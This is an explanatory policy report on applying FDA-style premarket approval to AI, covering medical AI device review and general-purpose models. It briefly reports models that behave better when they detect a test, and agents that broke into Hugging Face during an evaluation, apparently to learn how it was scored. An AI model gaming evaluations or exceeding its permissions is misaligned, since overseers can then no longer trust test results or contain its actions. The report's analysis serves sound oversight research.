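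| System | Required testing | Regulator's veto before release | Published criteria | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a hearing and then a federal court |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No, voluntary | No | No, the benchmark is classified | No formal decision to appeal |
| US export controls, as used on Fable | No | Not formally, but they forced the model offline | No | Very limited |
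| September 2026 accord | Outside audit promised, but not before each release | No | No, companies write their own | None needed |
| California and New York laws | Companies must describe their own risk assessments | No | Companies write most of their own | Courts decide on penalties |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Yes, by the developer | No, but the Commission can order a withdrawal later | Partly, in the law and the code of practice | Yes, in the EU courts |
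| China's rules for public generative AI services | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly about content | No specific route in the rules |

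## What happened when FDA review was applied to medical AI

AI developers need the FDA's permission to sell a product for a medical purpose. By December 2025, the agency had cleared or approved 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices, so there is a substantial record of how premarket review works for software.

### Which AI products count as medical devices

A model sold to find tumours in scans is a medical device, because its intended use is diagnosis. A general chatbot might give the same answer about the same scan without being a device, if its developer does not offer it for diagnosis. Diamond's walnuts likewise became a drug because of the claims on the packet.

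In 2016 Congress also excluded several kinds of health software from the definition of a device, in section 520(o) of the federal statute. These include billing and scheduling programs, patient records, software that only stores or displays data, and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to any disease. The most important exclusion for AI covers software that helps doctors make decisions, but only if it meets four conditions:

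- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It advises health professionals, not patients.
- It lets the professional check the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software.

Software that analyzes scans fails the first condition. A language model that advises doctors may have trouble meeting the fourth, because the reasons it gives are not always what produced its answer.

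The FDA revised its guidance on decision support and wellness products in January 2026, mostly in developers' favour. It had treated software that gave a doctor a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA also loosened its wellness guidance. In July 2025 it had warned the fitness band maker Whoop that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised device. Under the new guidance, companies can offer some features of this kind if they present them purely as wellness tools and make no medical claims.

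A chatbot that advises patients cannot use the decision support exclusion, so its developer has to rely on the product's intended use to avoid FDA regulation. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it invited users to connect their medical records but said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. That month, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said companies could offer software without FDA regulation if it simply provides information.

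Health chatbots have no formal exemption from FDA review. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and the way the company sells it, so a disclaimer does not settle whether the product is a medical device. But the agency has not said which chatbots count as devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the paper does not explain which functions are devices, and many developers need to know that first.

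The concept of intended use also fits language models poorly. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* from the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, notes that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine what such a model produces. A company could honestly sell a model for summarising medical notes and find that it also suggests diagnoses.

### How much evidence AI devices have

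In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (PLOS Digital Health, August 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for clinical trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
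| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial mainly measured outcomes for patients | 3 | 0.2% |

The last row includes only trials whose main measure was something like survival, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to work. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was the device's accuracy or another indirect measure, and in three more it was a process measure, such as how quickly staff worked. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and only nine trials had more than 500 participants. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

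The researchers used a program to extract trial registration numbers from the FDA's published summaries of 510(k) devices, and checked the matches by hand. They then searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles linked to those numbers. They also searched it for the names of devices and manufacturers together with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission".

This method could miss a lot. The FDA publishes its summary when it clears a device, so the summary would not normally mention a trial that began later. Some summaries were not available in full, and the researchers did not systematically look for unregistered studies. Manufacturers may also have unpublished results. Three is therefore a minimum, and the article's title overstates the certainty of the finding. The researchers also call all 34 trials prospective, meaning they followed patients forward in time, but their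 own breakdown lists four as retrospective.

A device without a registered trial may still have been tested. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports on an analysis of 903 AI devices that found clinical performance studies for 505 (56 percent) at the time of clearance. Most such testing uses previously collected data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 69 percent of the devices had a retrospective analysis, 9 percent had a formal clinical trial, and 23 percent had no reported clinical testing.

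Testing software on stored scans is a sensible way to measure its accuracy, but the effect on patients also depends on how doctors respond to it. Suppose a program catches 90 percent of tumours and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy scans. On a test set of 500 scans with tumours and 500 without, 90 percent of its alarms would be correct. In a screening programme where one person in 100 has a tumour, 1,000 scans would produce 108 alarms, and only nine would be correct. A reviewer can calculate these figures in advance, but it is much harder to predict whether doctors would start ignoring the alarms, or order 99 unnecessary biopsies, without watching them use the program.

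### Why 510(k) clearance allows this

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, the route that makers of antibody test kits used in the 1980s. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers the 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2023. Of these, 668 (97 percent) went through 510(k), three through full premarket approval, and 20 through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

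For 510(k) clearance, a company has to show that its device has the same intended use as an older one, and that any differences in technology do not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness. If the new software reads stored scans about as well as the old software, the FDA can clear it without knowing whether either helps patients. The older device may have reached the market through comparison with a still older one, so a whole line of products can depend on evidence that was thin to begin with.

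Companies have little reason to do more testing than clearance requires. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors, and often insurers' payment policies, reward clearance more than proof of clinical benefit. The software tested in a long trial may also be obsolete by the time the results arrive. In Carpenter and Ting's model, too, a firm stops testing once it has enough evidence for approval.

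The FDA can refuse to clear an AI device just as it can refuse to approve a drug, and the difference in the evidence behind them comes mostly from what the agency requires. If Congress required approval for AI models but accepted a comparison with last year's model as evidence, developers might learn very little about new dangers. Such a comparison would be a particularly poor test for frontier models, because the main worry is what a new model can do that the old one could not.

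### Recalls and hospital software

There is some evidence of problems after clearance. Lee and colleagues studied 950 AI devices and linked 6 percent of them to recalls, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. Nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

These numbers are hard to interpret. A software recall may mean only that the company sent out a correction, and the figures include no comparison with devices that don't use AI. On the other hand, a fault leads to a recall only if someone notices it. If a program misses a tumour, the result looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis, so a low recall rate would not be very reassuring either.

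Abulibdeh and colleagues also mention the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that more than half of American hospitals had installed. It missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients. But neither Epic's model nor IBM's Watson for Oncology appears to have had FDA clearance, although the researchers describe Watson as cleared. Both are better evidence about software that avoided FDA review than about the weakness of 510(k).

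Software that hospitals build for themselves raises a similar problem to laboratory-developed tests. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the government should neither regulate these models like commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

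### Software that changes after review

A drug stays the same after approval, but a developer may want to update software every few weeks. Normally a company needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. To avoid repeated reviews, the FDA lets the company include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application, describing which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again.

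A company might plan to retrain its scan-reading software every year on images from new hospitals, and release each version only if it does at least as well as the last one on a fixed set of tests. The FDA would review the plan once instead of reviewing every version. According to Covington, the agency accepted the first such plans as early as 2020. Congress explicitly authorised them in 2022.

This is one of the more promising ideas in device regulation for regulating AI more broadly, because it answers the objection that software changes too fast for approval. But it works only if the company can predict and control its changes. Many generative AI devices use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company develops and may update at any time, so the device maker might not know that its product has changed. In the discussion paper, the FDA asks whether contracts or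 technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to such updates.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

The FDA published the discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The paper does not commit the agency to anything. According to the web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not even draft guidance and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

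*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts software functions by risk along two axes. The first measures how much the software does and has four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting entirely on its own. The second measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A program that explains what cholesterol is would be low on both axes, while one that adjusted insulin doses on its own would be high on both.

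The FDA is considering an approach to testing that resembles the way medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. A device would first take standard tests of its knowledge, analysis and safety, which the FDA calls benchmarking. The developer would then confirm that the device works in more realistic conditions, for example by running it on real cases without letting it affect care, or by having clinicians judge its answers to people playing patients. The developer could also run a prospective study, but the paper does not say when the FDA would require one. If the FDA accepted benchmarks alone for most products, the new system could have the same weakness that Abulibdeh and colleagues found in the old one.

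The agency would evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the FDA, and device makers could refer to that file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that submitting the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. This division is reasonable for medicine, but it means that even the FDA's most ambitious ideas about AI would not require anyone to approve a general-purpose model.

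The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, writes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model developers, sent the FDA more detailed comments. It supports using the two axes to guide how much evidence a company should provide, but does not want them to become a new classification system. It also wants clear criteria and worked examples, because the difference between informing people and directing them is not obvious. It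 prefers tests of specific tasks to tests of general "competency", which might imply that a device can do more than it can.

The Chamber's best point is that sharp boundaries, like those in the FDA's proposed grid, encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. But the sharpest boundary is the existing one between devices and everything else, which the Chamber wants to keep. It asks the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before considering its risk.

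### Letting patients use devices before full authorisation

The FDA is already testing a way for some devices to reach patients earlier, in a pilot called TEMPO. It agrees not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while a company offers its device through a new Medicare payment programme and collects data on the results. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits this to devices without the potential for serious risk, for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain and depression. The agency expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, and expects them to apply for authorisation eventually.

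Four companies had joined the FDA's digital device pilot by 21 August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, has built a voice agent that provides cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, to people with significant depression or anxiety. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes 20-minute phone sessions that clinicians oversee.

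TEMPO resembles a clinical trial in that patients use a product while the company gathers evidence about it. But the FDA may also choose not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review, which protect people in trials. Many people with depression improve without treatment, so Limbic would need a good comparison group to show that its agent had helped.

A British commission, set up by the MHRA in September 2025, proposed a more formal approach a year later. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the main idea to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. The regulator would authorise a new model for use under close supervision, then authorise it more fully once it had proved safe in practice. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product was in use.

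The commission reasons that regulators designed the current system for products they can judge at a single point in time. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission also found that many manufacturers put their own AI products in Class I, the lowest risk category, and that some of these may need more oversight than self-registration. The government has not yet set out its response.

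Staged authorisation has the main advantage of drug trials, since fewer people are at risk while the evidence is weakest. Its success would depend on the regulator being willing to withdraw a product that hospitals had come to rely on. The FDA has had this difficulty with drugs it approves early on limited evidence, because some companies have taken years to finish the studies they promised.

Both schemes still depend on the developer saying that its product is for medical use. Limbic needs the FDA's cooperation because it offers its agent as a treatment for depression and anxiety. Someone could have a very similar conversation with a general chatbot, whose developer needs no authorisation and does not have to send the FDA any data. A company that is open about its medical purpose therefore faces more regulation than one that stays vague. The early biotechnology companies could not stay vague,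 because they needed doctors to prescribe their products.

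## Whether approval before sale could work for general-purpose AI

The FDA can review an AI product for doctors because the developer has said what it is for. General-purpose models have no such stated purpose, and they may also lack other things that drug approval relies on. Carpenter and Ezell list six: an identifiable product, identifiable firms, tests that measure known risks, testing that the regulator can see, development that it can see, and an industry structure that supports the rest. In 2024 they doubted that frontier AI met these conditions, but they did not call approval impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they thought AI might also come to meet the conditions over time. Later events have eased some of their doubts and made others more serious.

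### Identifying the product and the company

Drug regulators track molecules even more than they track companies. The law defines what counts as a new drug, and the molecule stays the same from one patient to the next, so the FDA can pool evidence from thousands of patients.

AI models are harder to define than drugs. A developer or customer can fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either change can make a model more dangerous, so a regulator would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new product. An incident involving one version might also reveal little about the risks of another.

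European law and several American proposals now define the product crudely, by the amount of computing power used to train a model. But the problem of versions has become more serious. A test of the original Fable, for example, would not have shown what users could do with the version Anthropic released after the export controls.

Change control plans like the FDA's could cover routine updates by a company that runs its own model, but not changes that outsiders make to a model they have downloaded.

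Drug developers are easier to identify than AI developers. A drug company has to claim a patent and pay for expensive trials, so regulators usually know who is developing what. In 2024 the leading AI developers were also well known, but Carpenter and Ezell thought that cheaper training might allow many smaller companies to enter the field. They also noted that the company deploying a model often did not build it and may lack the information needed to test it.

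The number of frontier developers has stayed small so far. The strictest rules in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have covered only about five. Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that only a handful of companies had the money and computing power to build such models. The doubt that a regulator could review so many companies is therefore weaker than it was, at least for developers. But far too many companies use their models for a regulator to review each one. The AI Now Institute observes that if every company that develops AI for its own use counts as part of the industry, Walmart is an AI company.

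### Testing for known risks

Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and good statistics on what happens to patients who suffer it. Trials are also large enough to estimate how often such harms occur.

Nothing similar exists for catastrophic AI risks, and Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the most important obstacle to approval. People can describe some of the dangers but can't estimate their probability well, and there may be others nobody has imagined. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators use, which also depend on someone thinking of the right scenario. The tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.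 But Carpenter and Ezell warn regulators not to impose the harshest restrictions just because someone can imagine a catastrophe.

Another problem is that an AI model may behave better when it is being tested, whereas a pill works the same way in a trial as in ordinary use. Carpenter and Ezell raised this possibility in 2024, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) now provides direct evidence for it. The paper found that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and that this awareness made them less likely to break rules covertly. A model might therefore do well in a test only because it recognised that it was being tested.

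On the other hand, tests have become good enough to stop some releases. In October 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI had shelved its newest model because tests raised concerns about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions (*“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). A regulator could reasonably refuse a model after results like these, but it would have much less reason to trust a model that passed, because the tests might have missed the danger. Recent evidence therefore supports using tests to reject models more than to certify that they are safe.

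### Seeing the tests and the development

American drug trials are hard to hide because the company must file an investigational new drug application (IND) and needs hospitals, doctors and statisticians to run the trial. But companies can neglect studies once they have permission to sell. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

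In 2024 AI developers published inconsistent information about their tests and may not have recorded some of them. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners. They write that an AI regulator could be misled if it saw only some of a company's tests, or if it saw all of them but none had detected the danger. It could also be misled if it had no information about a modified version of a model, even if it knew everything about the original.

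California's law and the European code of practice have since made testing somewhat easier to see, so the doubt is weaker than it was in 2024. But much of it remains, because developers still choose most of the tests, and no American regulator routinely receives the results at the same time as the company.

Drug companies also have trouble selling a secret product. Insurers generally pay only for treatments they recognise, so Carpenter and Ezell describe the insurance market as a de facto regulator. AI has no such check, but training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the data centre's owner might notice. Several American proposals set their threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company with 10,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion useful operations a second, would need about four months to reach that number. A project of this size would be difficult to hide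 from whoever supplied the chips or the electricity.

The computing-power threshold will become less useful as training methods improve. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) notes that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A developer may eventually be able to build a dangerous model without crossing a threshold that seems strict today. Fine-tuning can also add abilities with much less computing power than the original training. Computing power is therefore a good way to find the largest projects, but it doesn't measure what the finished models can do.

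### The professions around the regulator

The last condition is an industry structured so that the other conditions can be met. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best when a few large companies dominate an industry, because a regulator can keep track of them. AI meets this part of the condition for now.

After the FDA approves a drug, doctors can still decline to prescribe it and insurers can decline to pay for it. The AI Now Institute calls them a second line of defence when the FDA has not been careful enough, and finds little that plays the same role in AI.

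*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes making AI engineering a profession, with a licence required by law for engineers who build commercial AI products. Engineers would develop technical and ethical standards together and discipline those who broke them. An engineer whose manager wanted to skip a safety test might then have a professional duty to refuse. This is partly a form of self-governance, but the licence would make it legally binding.

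Companies have promised to hire external auditors, who could be the start of another supporting profession, although each company will choose its own auditors. This only slightly weakens the doubt raised in 2024.

### Dangers that drug approval was not built for

Even if AI met all six conditions, it would differ from drugs in ways that affect when a regulator should act and what it should look for.

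An AI model can do harm before anyone buys it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluation group, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. A rule that applied only to sales would have come too late to prevent this break-in or the similar ones by Anthropic's models. A rule requiring more tests could even have made such accidents more likely unless it also required developers to contain the models they were testing. For risky evaluations and models that companies use internally, AI would need an equivalent of the investigational new drug application (IND), which drug developers must file before testing a new drug on people.

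Theft is another danger before release. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and someone could copy them from a developer's computers and have the model without paying to train it. An abandoned drug, by contrast, can usually sit on a shelf without hurting anyone.

Recalling a model can be easier or harder than recalling a drug, depending on whether its developer has published the weights. In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the remaining Elixir Sulfanilamide, whereas Anthropic could make Fable unavailable by shutting it down on its own computers. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends that sites hosting dangerous models remove them, which might slow their spread but would not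 delete existing copies. The case for review before release is therefore much stronger for open weights than for a model that its developer can switch off.

AI also differs from drugs in who bears the risk. A patient usually takes a drug hoping to benefit, so the FDA can compare the risks and benefits for the same group of people. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the user gets what they wanted and the patients suffer. A more effective model would make the attack worse. Salvador argues that users and developers receive most of the rewards of AI while the largest risks fall on everyone else, so neither group has enough reason to be careful. A trial that measured only whether users were satisfied or unharmed would miss the harm to other people.

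Finally, AI models go out of date quickly. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months that AI models often last. If review were as slow as drug development, models would be obsolete by the time they were approved. But much of drug development is spent recruiting patients and following their health, and developers can run many AI tests much faster. If a model had to pass three stages of one month each, the delay would use up 20 to 30 percent of its expected life, which is substantial but not absurd. A fast review would still miss effects that take years to appear, such as changes in how children learn.

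### What a staged release would detect

Suppose a developer releases a model to 1,000 people, then to 100,000, then to 10 million. Each stage has new users, and the regulator can stop the release if it finds a serious problem. The table gives, for each stage, the chance that it includes at least one person affected by a problem or, in the last row, at least one person who would use the model for a serious attack. The frequencies are invented.

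| Problem | How common it is | 1,000 users | 100,000 users | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | 1 user in 500 | 86% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| A rare failure that deletes important files | 1 user in 50,000 | 2% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| Help with a serious attack | 1 user in 5 million | 0.02% | 2% | 86% |

Staged release works well for the first problem and fairly well for the second. About two of the first 1,000 users would receive the dangerous advice. If the developer recognised what had happened, it could fix the model before 20,000 of the final 10 million received similar advice.

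These percentages overstate the chance of detection, because someone has to notice the harm and connect it to the model. If the developer recognised only one case of bad medical advice in ten, its chance of catching the problem in the first stage would fall from 86 percent to about 18 percent. Researchers in a drug trial examine patients regularly, whereas an AI user may close the program without reporting what happened.

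The third problem would probably escape both early stages, and it might be much worse than a similarly rare side effect. A drug that injured one user in 5 million would injure about two people in the final stage. If two attackers each harmed 10,000 people, there would be 20,000 victims, and the attacks might be the first sign of the problem.

Attackers also choose when and how to use a model. They can wait until it is widely available, hide their purpose or split a suspicious task between several accounts. A developer would probably choose trustworthy people for the first stage, as the June executive order envisages. Early access would help these people find security flaws and repair their own systems before attackers had the model, but their good behaviour would be almost no evidence of what criminals would do later.

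Testers therefore have to look for dangerous misuse directly. For example, they could give two groups of scientists the same difficult task, using harmless materials, and let only one group use the model. If that group did much better, the regulator would have evidence that the model could help an attacker. This test resembles a clinical trial, but it can only measure what people are able to do with the model, not how many would try to misuse it.

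### What the proposals borrow from the FDA

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed a new federal agency to review dangerous algorithms before they reached the market. In a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute, Tutt compared complex drugs to algorithms whose inner workings are hard to understand. The FDA can judge such a drug by its effects. Disasters had forced regulators to act on drugs, and Tutt hoped they could act on algorithms before the same thing happened.

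Later proposals differ on what the regulator should approve. The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It thinks FDA methods fit particular applications best, because a tester can check whether a hiring tool or a medical program works for its purpose. It thinks the full range of harms from a general-purpose model may be impossible to identify in advance, and suggests that the methods financial regulators use for risks to the whole banking system might fit better. It would still require developers to document their models, including their training data, so that others could assess the applications.

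The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 20 experts and made a bolder proposal. It recommends requiring approval for general-purpose models themselves, and a second approval for some high-risk uses, based on the FDA's process for the riskiest medical devices. Developers would have to show that a model should be approved, and outside auditors would check their evidence. Developers would also have to notify regulators before large training runs, and restrict or retire any model that proved harmful.

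Reviewing the underlying model is better suited to the danger of misuse. A model could help someone carry out a cyberattack even if no company had built an application for that purpose, so a regulator that reviewed only applications might never examine that danger. But the AI Now Institute is right that approval of the underlying model would be much less informative than approval of a drug. One regulator could check the model for a few extreme dangers while others judge whether particular applications work.

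Salvador would start earlier still, requiring developers to get permission before training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer would have to describe the model, predict how its abilities would develop and show that it could prevent theft. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on a list of requirements and a test for each. The developer would need a second permission before deployment, and the regulator could order a recall later.

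Salvador takes this process mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies new aircraft designs, and borrows some principles from drug trials. The process would deal better with theft and other dangers before release than approval only at the point of sale. Salvador admits that a company might still secretly use a model internally, report false results or deploy a different model from the one the regulator had approved.

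The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton made a simpler proposal on a podcast in October 2026. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) also reports it. According to 凤凰网, Hinton said that a drug company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to persuade the FDA that its product is safe, and that AI developers should face at least a similar requirement. Like FDA approval, this would put the burden of proof on the developer. *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that the idea had come up at a closed briefing for American senators. Hinton was slightly encouraged, but recognised that the senators who attended were already more worried about AI than most.

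Hinton opposes stopping AI development because of its value to science, medicine and education. But he guesses that the situation could become much worse within a year or two as people use AI to improve AI. If so, a regulator would have to start regulating before it had good tests. Carpenter and Ezell would prefer to learn from lighter rules first, though they acknowledge the worst risks might leave no chance to learn from mistakes.

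### Objections and replies

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval before an AI model is released might violate the First Amendment. Models produce text and other information, so the requirement could count as a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before it is published. American courts rarely allow such restraints.

The objection is strongest against a regulator that judges the opinions a model expresses, as China's does. A test of whether a model can break into computers is easier to defend, because the regulator doesn't need to judge what the model says about politics. The AI Now Institute suggests that approval before sale might survive a legal challenge better than approval before marketing. It also notes that some lawyers see more room for rules requiring companies to disclose facts about their services. A court could still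 strike down an approval requirement. Congress would have to define the regulator's powers clearly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law.

Another objection is that approval protects large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and survive delays that would ruin a start-up. Javorsky, who supports an FDA for AI, agrees that the cost of drug regulation has driven out many small companies and made others dependent on large ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes lighter rules and practical help for small developers with few users. Salvador's threshold would exempt most of them, and the cost of testing should matter less to a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The rules should still depend on what a model can do, because a small company's model could be just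 as useful to an attacker as a large company's.

Large companies might also gain too much influence over the regulator. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that fees from industry pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work, and objects that the agency has to report to companies on how it uses the money. Renting computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to test their products could give those companies further influence over an AI regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute nonetheless supports mandatory industry fees, so that regulators have enough money to be independent. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by setting the fees itself and giving the regulator its own computers.

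Foreign competition is a more serious difficulty. Developers might move to countries with looser rules, or American companies might lose their lead while waiting for approval. Javorsky replies that the United States accounted for nearly 59 percent of the value of the world's biotechnology sector in 2021, and credits the FDA's incentives and safeguards for this. The American example shows that an industry can prosper under strict approval, but it is weak evidence that approval caused the success, since American biotechnology also benefited from generous research funding and high drug prices.

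Countries do not always compete by lowering their standards. Carpenter and Ezell point out that European countries long had less demanding drug rules than the United States but eventually moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider the European rules stricter. An approval law could also cover every company that sells to Americans, wherever it is based, so a company could not easily avoid the law by moving abroad.

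But these replies work better for drugs than for AI. A bad drug mostly harms patients in the country that approves it, while people can use a dangerous model allowed in one country to attack computers anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules would matter far more for AI. Without them, American approval could still reduce the danger from American models, but it would help less if foreign developers released equally capable ones.

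The remaining objection is that nobody has defined "safety". Critics ask who would define it and how long proving it would take, and they insist that any assessment should count the benefits people lose while they wait. Counting those benefits is reasonable, and the FDA already weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. The AI Now Institute wants AI developers to provide evidence of benefits too. But a regulator assessing a general-purpose model would have to compare things as different as faster programming, better medical advice and a small chance of a terrible attack.

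A regulator could avoid some of this by asking narrower questions, such as whether the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, whether outsiders can remove its safeguards, and whether the developer can stop it from acting outside a test environment. Salvador's list of requirements follows this approach, which would at least let developers know in advance what evidence they needed. Passing would not show that a model was safe in general, because the list would cover only dangers that people had thought of. The regulator would still have to decide how much help is "substantial", and that would depend partly on how much delay the public would accept.
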